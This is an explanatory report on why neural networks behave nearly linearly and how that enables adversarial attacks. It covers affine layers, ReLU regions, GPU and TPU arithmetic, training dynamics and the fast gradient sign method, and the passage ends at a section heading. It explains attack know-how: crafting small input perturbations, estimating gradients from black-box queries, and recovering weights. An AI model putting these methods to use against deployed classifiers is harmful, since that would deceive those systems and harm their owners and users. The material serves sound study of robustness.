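# Near-linearity in neural networks and the attacks it makes possible

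## What a neural network computes, and four meanings of "nearly linear"

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The input may be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or a numerical code for a piece of text. The output is a list of scores, one for each thing the photograph might show or each word that might come next. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and close to a given input the network often behaves roughly like a linear function. Since 2014 researchers have proposed that this near-linearity explains why some attacks on networks work while taking little effort. Some of these attacks alter an input very slightly to make the network produce a wrong output, and others recover a network's secret weights from its outputs.

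"Nearly linear" has at least four meanings in this literature, and an attack that depends on one of them may not benefit from the other three.

### Layers and activation functions

The basic part of a neural network is the affine map, which multiplies the input vector x by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b to give Wx + b. Strictly, a linear function has no b, but people in this field say "linear" for both. Stacking affine maps gains nothing, because W2(W1x + b1) + b2 equals (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2), which is a single affine map. Designers therefore put an activation function, a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, between one affine map and the next. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a feedforward network as affine maps alternating with an activation function. One unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds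 a constant and applies the activation function to the result. The most familiar activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

Here is a network small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2)

f = 2·h1 − 3·h2

It is a weighted sum of two activation-function units, an instance of the general form that Ye (2026) gives for a shallow network in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*.

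At the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and f is 4. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. Here it is (2, 2), since only h1 is active. The tangent at (1, 1) is the affine function with the same value and gradient as f there, which is 4 + 2(x1 − 1) + 2(x2 − 1). At (1.5, 1.5) the tangent gives 6, which is also the value of f. At (3, 1) it gives 8, but f is 5 because h2 is active there. The difference of 3 is the linearisation error at that point.

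The tangent did not go wrong gradually. The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 = 2 cut the plane into four regions, and within each region f is exactly affine:

| Region | Active units | f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 0, x1 < 2 | h1 | 2x1 + 2x2 | (2, 2) |
| x1 + x2 > 0, x1 > 2 | h1 and h2 | −x1 + 2x2 + 6 | (−1, 2) |
| x1 + x2 < 0, x1 < 2 | none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| x1 + x2 < 0, x1 > 2 | h2 | −3x1 + 6 | (−3, 0) |

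Past x1 = 2, raising x1 lowers f, which is the opposite of what the gradient at (1, 1) would suggest.

### Scores, budgets and attackers

A classifier outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each one by the sum of all the exponentials. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes. Suppose that f gives the score of the right class, the input is (1, 1), and the only other class has a fixed score of 3. The margin is then 4 − 3 = 1, and softmax gives the right class a probability of about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability (about 0.31 here). An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

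An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The max norm of a change is the size of its largest entry, so a max-norm budget lets the attacker move every input number by up to epsilon at once. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses the max norm with budgets such as 4/255, which lets every pixel move by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

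In the small network, the attacker wants to push f below 3. The gradient is (2, 2), so the attacker lowers both inputs. Under the max norm, this lowers f by 4 times epsilon, so any budget above 0.25 is enough. At (0.7, 0.7), for example, f is 2.8 and the rival wins. Under the Euclidean norm, the same direction lowers f by only 2.83 times epsilon, so the attacker needs a budget of about 0.354. More generally, if the margin is an affine function of the input, the attack succeeds when the budget times the size of the margin's gradient exceeds the margin. Here "size" means the sum of the absolute entries for a max-norm budget and the Euclidean length for a Euclidean budget.

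All this requires the attacker to compute or estimate the gradient. Someone with access to the weights (white-box access) can compute it with one backward pass through the network, as training already does. Someone who sees only the network's answers (black-box access) can estimate it by changing each input number slightly and measuring how the output changes, if the answers include scores and not just a label. For example, the small network returns 4 at (1, 1) and 4.02 at (1.01, 1), so the slope along x1 is 2. This simple method takes one extra query per input number, which means two for the small network but 150,000 for a photograph with that many input numbers.

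### Four meanings

The least demanding sense is that of *exactly linear layers*. Each affine map in a network is exactly linear at every scale, whatever surrounds it. This remains true of current language models, although few of them use plain ReLU any more. *Prox* (2026) describes how gated units have largely superseded ReLU and its smoother relative GELU, with SwiGLU the most widely adopted variant, in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU block computes

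(xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth curve shaped roughly like ReLU. The block contains three ordinary matrices. An attack that targets a single matrix can ignore everything else in the formula.

A stronger property is that the whole network is *exactly piecewise linear*, like the small network above. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) formally defines a piecewise linear function as one that is affine on each of finitely many flat-sided regions that cover the input space. Feedforward ReLU networks with a linear output layer have this property. For any fixed set of active units, each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so the network is a composition of affine maps, which is itself affine. Methods for recovering a ReLU network's weights from its outputs,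 such as the one in *Navigating the Deep* (2025), use this structure.

A network can have a great many pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute exactly where a straight line through input space crosses from one piece to the next. They applied the method to three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The line from an all-black image to a test image crossed about 2,600 pieces on average in the smallest network and about 14,000 in the largest.

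SwiGLU breaks exact piecewise linearity because it multiplies two functions of the input, one of which is curved. Attention, the part of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) that mixes information between positions in a text, breaks it too. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that practical transformers compute attention weights with softmax, which uses exponentials. A theorem that relies on the flat regions of ReLU networks therefore does not carry over to a model with SwiGLU or softmax attention.

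What an attacker who follows gradients wants is something else again, that the network be *locally linear* at the scale of the attack: the tangent at the input should predict the output well everywhere within the budget. Qin and colleagues measure this on the loss ℓ, by the worst linearisation error that any permitted change δ can produce:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss at the input. Apply the same measure to f in the small network, at (1, 1) and under the max norm. It is zero for every budget up to 1. At a budget of 2 it is 4, and the worst point is (−1, −1), where the tangent predicts −4 but h1 has switched off and f is 0. So a claim of local linearity means little without a budget attached. Any smooth function looks straight from close enough.

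The remaining sense concerns the network's internal activations, which are the numbers its hidden units produce. A *feature direction* is a direction in these activations along which some property of the input varies. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in this way, with each active feature adding its own vector in proportion to its strength. They say that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

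Whether a direction exists depends on exactly which property one looks for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a language model that other researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe, which is an affine map fitted to read a property off the activations, distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the property was instead whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature has its own direction, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that some features do.

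### Why one does not give another

Every ordinary network has exactly linear layers, so we can't use them to tell which of the other three properties a network has. Those three are also independent of one another, as examples can show.

A function can be piecewise linear and still far from locally linear. A fine zigzag is one example, and the small network at a budget of 2 is a milder one. Sotoudeh and Thakur first tested whether an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, and found that they lie many regions apart. The linear explanation doesn't require them to share a region, though, since neighbouring regions might have nearly the same slope. So Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared slopes, and found that the gradient between the two images differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. A function can also be nearly locally linear without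 being piecewise linear. Qin and colleagues trained such networks using softplus, log(1 + e^x), a smoothed ReLU that is not exactly straight anywhere.

Piecewise linearity does not imply that features are directions. In the small network, x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 3 exactly when h1 does, so the hidden units determine whether the condition holds. But the "yes" cases sit between two groups of "no" cases, so no single direction separates them. Local linearity does not imply feature directions either. Suppose two internal activations equal cos t and sin t, where t is the time of the week as an angle. When t changes by 0.1, a linear approximation of each activation is off by at most 0.005, yet the days of the week still lie around a circle. Lee and colleagues list such circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

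Feature directions also don't imply anything about the function from input to output. The same survey lists Llama 3 8B as having linear directions for category relations (a word and the broader class it belongs to), but the model uses SwiGLU, so it is not piecewise linear. A network can also have a feature direction without being locally linear. Suppose one internal activation is sin(1000x), and call that the feature. It has a direction by construction, but the output can go through a whole cycle when x changes by 0.0063.

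Whether a function is linear depends on how addition and scaling are defined. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (Berman, Hallak and Shocher, 2025) places a matrix between two invertible networks and redefines addition and scaling so that the whole construction is exactly linear under the new operations. That is a legitimate use of the word, but the attacks in this report add small numbers to pixels, so "linear" here means linear under ordinary addition and scaling.

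### The thesis in four premises

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the idea that near-linearity explains adversarial examples. It argues that designers choose ReLU and similar units because near-linear behaviour makes networks easier to optimise, and that the same behaviour leaves them vulnerable to linear perturbations that take little computation to find. When hardware is included, the argument has four premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

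1. *Hardware and training favour near-linear parts.* Elhage and colleagues observe that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, counted in arithmetic operations. Strongly nonlinear parts that ran as fast and trained as well would refute the premise. SwiGLU is a mild test of it, since designers adopted a unit that multiplies two functions of the input together, though one that still spends most of its arithmetic on matrices.

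2. *Networks built from such parts are nearly linear in their inputs.* This does not follow from the parts alone, because thousands of small kinks can add up to a sharp bend. What would refute it is a large linearisation error within the attacker's budget, and the published measurements disagree. Against the 250% of Sotoudeh and Thakur stands *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which found networks close to their linear approximation at moderate distances from an image, though less so in adversarial directions. The networks in that study had been through training for robustness, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

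3. *Attacks on nearly linear functions are cheap to compute.* For an affine function this is just arithmetic: the best max-norm attack moves every input by epsilon according to the sign of its gradient entry, which is the recipe of the fast gradient sign method. Linear models are cheap to work with in related settings too. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, use a linear classifier to compute small image changes that spoil photographs as training data. It takes them less than one GPU minute for CIFAR-10, where an earlier method built on deep networks took over 15 GPU hours. To refute the premise one would need nearly linear networks whose gradients an attacker cannot obtain at reasonable cost, and restricting access to answers only is an attempt at that.

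4. *Such attacks therefore succeed.* A network that is nearly linear and also hard to fool would refute this, and such networks exist. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured local linearity error on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found it about two orders of magnitude lower in robustly trained models than in an ordinary one. Taken literally, then, the premise is false. The rule for affine functions shows what is missing from it. Divide the weights 2 and −3 in the small network by ten and keep the margin at 1, and a budget of 0.25 now moves f by 0.1 instead of 1. The function is exactly as linear as before and the attack fails. Near-linearity makes the attacker's best move easy to find, but whether that move does any damage depends on how steep the gradient is compared with the margin.

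## Why networks are built from nearly linear parts: hardware and training

The first premise holds for two reasons: chips multiply matrices very fast, and networks whose layers are close to linear are easier to train. These reasons support different conclusions, though writers often conflate them. The speed of matrix multiplication is a reason to use exactly linear layers, but it has almost no bearing on how curved the functions between those layers should be. Designers avoid strong curvature in those functions because it makes networks harder to train.

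### How a matrix unit works

Fetching a number from memory is slow compared with multiplying it, so a chip runs fastest when it can use each number many times. Matrix multiplication allows this, whereas an activation function uses each number only once. To multiply two n × n matrices, a chip reads 2n² numbers and performs n³ multiply-adds. For n = 128, that is 32,768 numbers and about 2.1 million multiply-adds, or 64 multiply-adds for every number read.

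Google's AI chips (TPUs) exploit this with a grid of small multipliers, each connected directly to its neighbours. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* and *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, the chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one per cell, then streams the layer's inputs through. On each clock cycle, a cell multiplies its weight by the input passing through, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. Finished sums leave at the far edge, and the chip doesn't access memory in between. A grid of 128 × 128 cells performs 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle, and the two newest designs that Google Cloud lists use 256 × 256 cells. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) get a similar effect from Tensor Cores, which NVIDIA says multiply and add small matrices in a single instruction.

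These units can only multiply and add. A TPU computes activation functions and softmax on a separate vector unit. A GPU uses its general-purpose cores for simple operations on single numbers, and special function units for exponentials and similar functions.

The units that handle everything other than matrix multiplication are much slower. *FlashAttention-2* (2023), which describes a program for computing attention on GPUs, reports that NVIDIA's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication in 16-bit numbers and 19.5 trillion for everything else in 32-bit numbers. At these rates, an operation outside a matrix product takes 16 times as long as one inside it. The later H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second, and *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports 133.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its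 general-purpose cores. That ratio is about 7, but the change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for the slower units makes it a poor guide to any trend.

Exponentials are even slower. The table gives operations per clock cycle for each streaming multiprocessor, counting a multiply-add as two operations. A GPU has a hundred or more of these multiprocessors.

| NVIDIA generation | 16-bit matrix operations | Exponentials | Ratio |
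|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 4,096 | 16 | 256 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8,192 | 16 | 512 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 8,192 | 32 | 256 |
| Rubin | 16,384 | 32 or 64 | 512 or 256 |

The Hopper and Blackwell rows and the B300's exponential figure come from *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). The B300's matrix figure is based on the assumption that 16-bit throughput stayed level, as 8-bit throughput did in NVIDIA's table. NVIDIA gives Rubin's figures only as multiples of Blackwell's: twice the matrix throughput per clock, twice the 32-bit exponentials and four times the 16-bit exponentials.

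### What a curved activation function costs

A network computes very few activations relative to multiply-adds, so the ratio of 512 to 1 is a weaker reason to avoid curved activation functions than it looks. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the matrix has 4,096² entries. The layer therefore performs about 16.8 million multiply-adds for each input vector and applies the activation function 4,096 times, which is 4,096 multiply-adds per activation.

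On one Blackwell multiprocessor, the matrix product takes 4,096 cycles. Computing one exponential per activation takes 256 cycles, a sixteenth as long, and the chip can do part of that work while the matrix units are busy. SiLU, the activation function in a SwiGLU block, also needs a division, which roughly doubles the 256 cycles. A TPU core with four 128 × 128 grids would finish the same matrix product in 256 cycles. Its vector unit has 2,048 arithmetic units, so each elementary step of the activation function takes 2 cycles. A function with ten such steps would add 20 cycles, or 8%, if none of them overlapped with the matrix product.

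In a SwiGLU block, with its three matrices, the curve matters even less: an input 4,096 wide needs 12,288 multiply-adds for each SiLU.

Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, measured how much time an easier-to-compute activation function saves. Hu replaced SiLU in Llama 3 8B with a version built on a cubic polynomial, which general-purpose cores can evaluate in a few multiply-adds. Training throughput on Blackwell chips rose by 2.7%, measured over whole training steps. In a model with many expert sub-networks, the same kind of replacement in the experts' SwiGLU units raised throughput by 8.0%, but the new code also merged the activation with the gating step, which reduces memory traffic whichever function is used. When Hu timed the functions in isolation on data too large for the chip's cache, the speed-up ranged from 1.70 times to none, because faster arithmetic saves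 little time when the chip is waiting for memory.

These figures compare a slower and a faster way of computing nearly the same curve, so they do not measure all the computation a curve requires. They do show that the amount of computation has little to do with curvature. Squaring a number takes one multiplication, so x² takes less computation than SiLU even though it bends everywhere. Any cubic takes three fused multiply-adds, whether it is almost straight or turns twice within the working range. A designer could use a strongly curved activation function that takes a few percent of the running time.

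### Where exponentials do limit speed

For every pair of positions in a text, attention multiplies two vectors to compute a score, takes the exponential of the score for the softmax, and uses the result to weight a third vector. With vectors of length 128, a common choice, each pair requires 512 matrix operations and one exponential. The 4,096-wide layer had 8,192 operations per activation, so attention computes exponentials 16 times as often per matrix operation as that layer computes activations.

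*Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) estimates that on an H100 the exponentials take about half as long as attention's matrix products. Blackwell doubled the speed of the matrix products but did not speed up the exponentials, so the two now take about the same time. Zadouri and colleagues also find them equal, at 1,024 cycles each for a block of 128 × 128 scores. The softmax has to run between two matrix products, and NVIDIA describes Blackwell's matrix units sitting idle until it finishes. Smaller number formats widen the gap because 4-bit arithmetic speeds up the products but not the work between them, as *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) points out. Intel's Gaudi 2 has no dedicated unit for exponentials, and the *Inquiry into Datacenter TCO* found that softmax becomes its bottleneck on long texts.

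In three cases where the exponential in softmax slowed computation, engineers kept it and changed the hardware or the code. Zadouri and colleagues computed some of the exponentials with a polynomial on the general-purpose cores. A cubic was accurate enough, with a largest relative error of 0.390% after rounding to 16 bits, compared with 0.389% for the hardware unit. NVIDIA doubled the exponential units in Blackwell Ultra and reports about 35% faster attention in the forward pass at 8-bit precision. Google similarly rebalanced the vector unit in its TPU 8t, which Google Cloud says lets softmax overlap better with matrix work.

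### Gradients through many layers

Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes with it. The chain rule gives this rate by working backwards from the output, and for a weight in the first layer it multiplies one factor for every later layer. With a single unit per layer, each factor is w·φ′(z), the weight times the slope of the activation function φ at that unit's input z. Over 50 layers, factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005, so the early layers hardly learn, while factors of 1.1 multiply to about 117, which makes the early layers' updates far too large.

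A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so one weight can keep the factor by which a layer multiplies the gradient at 1 for every input. No single weight can do this for a strongly curved function, because its slope changes with the input. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), once the standard activation function, has a slope of 0.25 at zero, where it is steepest, and about 0.018 at z = 4. Twenty sigmoid layers with weights of 1 shrink a gradient to less than a trillionth of its original size.

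Goodfellow and colleagues list the remedies in use by 2014 and observe that all of them make networks more linear. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 wherever it is active. Maxout units return the largest of several affine functions. Designers who kept the sigmoid tuned their networks so that each unit's input z stayed mostly near zero, where the curve is almost the straight line 1/2 + z/4. At z = 0.5, the two differ by only 0.0025.

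Careful initialisation keeps the factors near 1 at the start of training. Suppose each unit in a ReLU network sums n inputs with random weights of mean zero and variance s². The mean square of the sum is then n·s² times the mean square of the inputs, and ReLU halves it by setting negative sums to zero. Choosing s² = 2/n cancels the halving. With s² = 1/n, the signal's mean square would halve in every layer, and only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it would remain after 50 layers.

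A residual connection (or skip connection) adds a block's input to its output. The block then computes x + g(x), and its factor in the gradient is 1 plus the slope of g. If those slopes stay between −0.02 and 0.02, the product over 50 blocks lies between 0.36 and 2.7. Without the added input, slopes of 0.02 would multiply to about 10⁻⁸⁵. Transformers put a residual connection around every attention block and every feed-forward block, which is a large part of why very deep transformers can be trained. Where g(x) is small compared with x, the block is close to the identity function and therefore close to linear.

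This is the best support for the first premise, but it gives the second premise little support. For example, applying the nearly linear block x + 0.02x² 50 times produces a clearly nonlinear function. For initial inputs up to 0.5, no block changes its input by more than 2%. Yet an initial input of 0.25 comes out as 0.33 and one of 0.5 as 0.99, so doubling the input almost triples the output.

### Deep kernel shaping

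Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, asked what these remedies have in common. They tracked the cosine of the angle between two inputs as they passed through a freshly initialised network. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a wide network, the cosine after a layer depends almost entirely on the cosine before it, and the function from one to the other is called the layer's C map.

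For a wide linear layer with random weights, the C map leaves the cosine unchanged. For a ReLU layer without added constants it is

c → (√(1 − c²) + c·(π − arccos c)) / π

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine c rises from 0 to 0.32 after the first layer, 0.49 after the second, 0.60 after the third and about 0.99 after 50. Almost any other pair of inputs ends up with much the same cosine. In such a map, which Martens and colleagues call degenerate, the distance between two outputs no longer depends on the distance between the inputs. They argue, partly from theory about very wide networks, that gradient descent then either trains very slowly or generalises badly. ReLU delays the collapse compared with more strongly curved functions but does not prevent it, which fits their description of the standard remedies as incomplete.

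Deep kernel shaping replaces each activation function φ(z) with a·φ(bz + c) + d, where the constants are calculated from the structure of the whole network, including its depth. For example, tanh(z) turns 1 into 0.76, but 10·tanh(z/10) turns 1 into 0.997 because it uses only the nearly straight middle of the curve. Distortions compound from layer to layer, so a deeper network needs a gentler curve in each layer.

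With this change, ordinary gradient descent trained residual networks without normalisation layers (which rescale activations to a standard size) on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 about as fast as standard designs, though the networks generalised slightly worse. When the change was combined with a stronger optimiser called K-FAC, the networks did not need residual connections either, but K-FAC alone was not enough to remove that need. The method worked for many activation functions, including the sigmoid.

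Martens and colleagues also avoid making the network "too linear". The weights of such a network must move far from their initial values before it becomes noticeably nonlinear, which limits what it can learn through gradient descent. A trainable network therefore needs layers that are nearly linear but still retain some nonlinearity.

All of this describes a network at initialisation, and one that starts nearly linear may not stay that way. The constants in a·φ(bz + c) + d do not restrict what the network can compute, since the affine maps on either side could undo them, and training can push units into the curved parts of φ.

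### The 2014 test of the alternative

If near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, strongly nonlinear ones should resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with radial basis function (RBF) networks. The output of an RBF unit falls off exponentially with the square of the distance between the input and a stored centre μ. The unit therefore responds only to inputs near μ, whereas a linear unit responds to any input that lies far enough in a certain direction, however unfamiliar.

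"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an attack on a shallow RBF network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attack used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Confidence can fall this low because an RBF network scores each class separately, so its ten scores don't have to sum to one and can all be low. Ordinary networks under the same attack made more mistakes and were highly confident in them. On 10,000 images of random noise, where any answer with more than 50% confidence counted as an error, the RBF network made no errors, while a linear softmax classifier failed on 59.8%.

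Calling the RBF network "resistant" overstates the result, because it misclassified more than half of the adversarial examples. Its confidence was low when it was wrong, but that helps only if whoever uses the output checks the confidence. The attack also follows the function's tangent, which approximates such a curved function poorly, so an attacker who took several smaller steps might have done more damage. The network also behaved partly like a linear one. When it and the linear softmax classifier both misread digits built to fool a maxout network, the RBF network chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.3% of the time, and the softmax classifier did so 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues infer from a similar figure that the RBF network has "a strong linear component".

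Shallow RBF networks generalise poorly because a shifted or thicker digit lies far from every centre. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adding depth, using a variety of models with quadratic units, but every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data.

The shape of a radial basis function unit suggests why networks of such units are hard to train. The unit returns e^(−d²/2) at distance d from its centre, so its steepness falls from 0.61 at d = 1 to about 0.00002 at d = 5. Images with hundreds of pixels tend to lie far from most centres, where the training algorithm would get almost no gradient from most units. An attacker would have almost no gradient to follow there for the same reason.

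Training and gradient-based attacks both depend on the gradient that reaches the first layer. Let z₁ = W₁x + b₁ for the first layer of any network, and let δ₁ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z₁. Training uses δ₁xᵀ, the gradient with respect to W₁, and the attacker uses W₁ᵀδ₁, the gradient with respect to the input. Whatever keeps δ₁ from vanishing during backpropagation therefore helps both, which is why the attacker's gradient is usually available. Whether it stays a good guide over the whole perturbation budget depends on local linearity.

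### A claim about training, not about chips

Goodfellow and colleagues summarise their position as "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". As a solution, they propose better optimisation methods that can train more nonlinear models. Their argument does not involve chips, and NVIDIA's first Tensor Cores came three years after their paper, in 2017.

A later survey of adversarial attacks restated the idea as networks being forced to behave linearly for "computational gains". The mistake is easy to make because "cheap" and "efficient" can describe a training run as well as a chip. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If speed on chips were the reason, faster exponential units should lead designers towards networks that are harder to attack, and the operation count doesn't support that.

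The RBF network is the clearest example of a strongly nonlinear design that hardware does not rule out. The squared distance between an input x and a centre μ is |x|² − 2μ·x + |μ|², and a single matrix product computes the middle term for 4,096 centres. An RBF layer of that size would run on today's matrix units at almost the speed of a ReLU layer, with one additional exponential per unit. Training was the obstacle in 2014, when nobody in the experiment could get deep RBF networks to learn.

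It is less clear how much can be concluded from that failure. It was one unsuccessful search, using plain stochastic gradient descent, shortly before residual connections and normalisation layers came into use. Deep kernel shaping later made the sigmoid work in very deep networks, so an activation function that is hard to train with one method may be trainable with another. But deep kernel shaping relies on the more nearly linear part of the sigmoid, so the trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack remains.

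Current language models contradict the general claim that only nearly linear units train well. Attention and SwiGLU both multiply functions of the input together, and designers have trained very large models with them. If both inputs to a SwiGLU unit equal x, for example, it computes x·SiLU(x), which is 0.73 at x = 1 and 3.52 at x = 2, so doubling the input multiplies the output by almost five.

Gated units such as SwiGLU show that a network can have strong curvature and still train successfully, but their curvature differs from the kind that protected the RBF network. When a SwiGLU unit has a large positive input, its response keeps growing as the input grows, as a linear unit's does, but faster. The quadratic units in the RBF network, which resisted attack in 2014, responded only weakly to unfamiliar inputs.

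## The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They could produce them reliably but had no theory of where they came from. Their procedure, described in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), uses an optimiser called L-BFGS to search, over many steps, for a very small change to an image that makes the network give a chosen wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets of input space so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that every image has one nearby. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes.

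Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison with rational numbers into a classifier that labels an irrational number by its sign and a rational number by the opposite of its sign. It is right about practically every number drawn at random, yet an arbitrarily small change to the number can make it wrong. They objected that nobody had explained why training would produce anything so strange. Szegedy and colleagues did describe deep networks as highly nonlinear, and later authors turned this into the claim that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. But Szegedy and colleagues had also fooled softmax classifiers with no hidden layers, which are linear up to the final softmax, and this fits the claim badly.

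Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite a year later: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### How small changes add up

Their argument starts from a linear score w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the attack shifts the score by w·η, which is the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. With a max-norm budget of epsilon, no product can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and each one reaches that limit when ηᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). The largest possible shift is therefore epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, that comes to εmn.

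Random noise of the same size moves the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, the products of the weights and the changes have random signs and mostly cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) shift is then ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights of equal size this is εm√n, so the worst change moves the score √n times as far. This ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 input numbers.

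Unequal weights lower the ratio. It falls from 388 to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and to 10 if the score depends equally on only 100 inputs. Still, for any score that spreads its weight over many inputs, one particular pattern of tiny changes has an effect that random noise would practically never produce.

Ordinary digital images store 8 bits per colour value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should therefore ignore changes below that size. But a linear score still responds to them, because it adds up all the changes that align with its weights, however small they are in any single pixel. They call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture.

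### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear in its input, so Goodfellow and colleagues replace its loss ℓ by the tangent at the image:

ℓ(x + η) ≈ ℓ(x) + η·∇ℓ(x)

The right-hand side has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of w. The change that raises it most is therefore

η = ε·sign(∇ℓ(x))

and this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one backward pass to get the gradient and one addition to apply the change, where L-BFGS has to go back to the network again and again.

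FGSM is exact for logistic regression with two classes, because the score is linear. If the label y is +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))), and its gradient with respect to the image x has the same signs as −y·w. FGSM therefore adds one fixed pattern to every image of one class and subtracts it from every image of the other. Each image's margin y(w·x + b) falls by exactly epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights.

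Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. With a budget of 0.25, as in the RBF experiment, FGSM raised the error to 99%. They then attacked a range of other models:

| Model | Data | Budget | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
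| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A budget of 0.25 is large, about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it moves each value by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A change of one brightness step was enough to make GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph of a panda, although this was shown on only one image.

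The softmax classifier did worse against FGSM than the deep maxout network, as one would expect if linearity is the weakness and FGSM is exact only for linear functions. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, so the errors don't come from quirks of individual networks that averaging would cancel out. Training on random noise didn't help either. A maxout network trained on digits with random changes of ±0.25 to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM digits. This is because the dot product of random noise with the gradient averages to zero, so the noisy training digits rarely contain the pattern that causes the errors.

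A different test counted against the pockets guess. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded the ten logits. The logits rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances. If adversarial examples lay in small pockets, right and wrong answers should have alternated at short intervals.

### Why one attack fools several models

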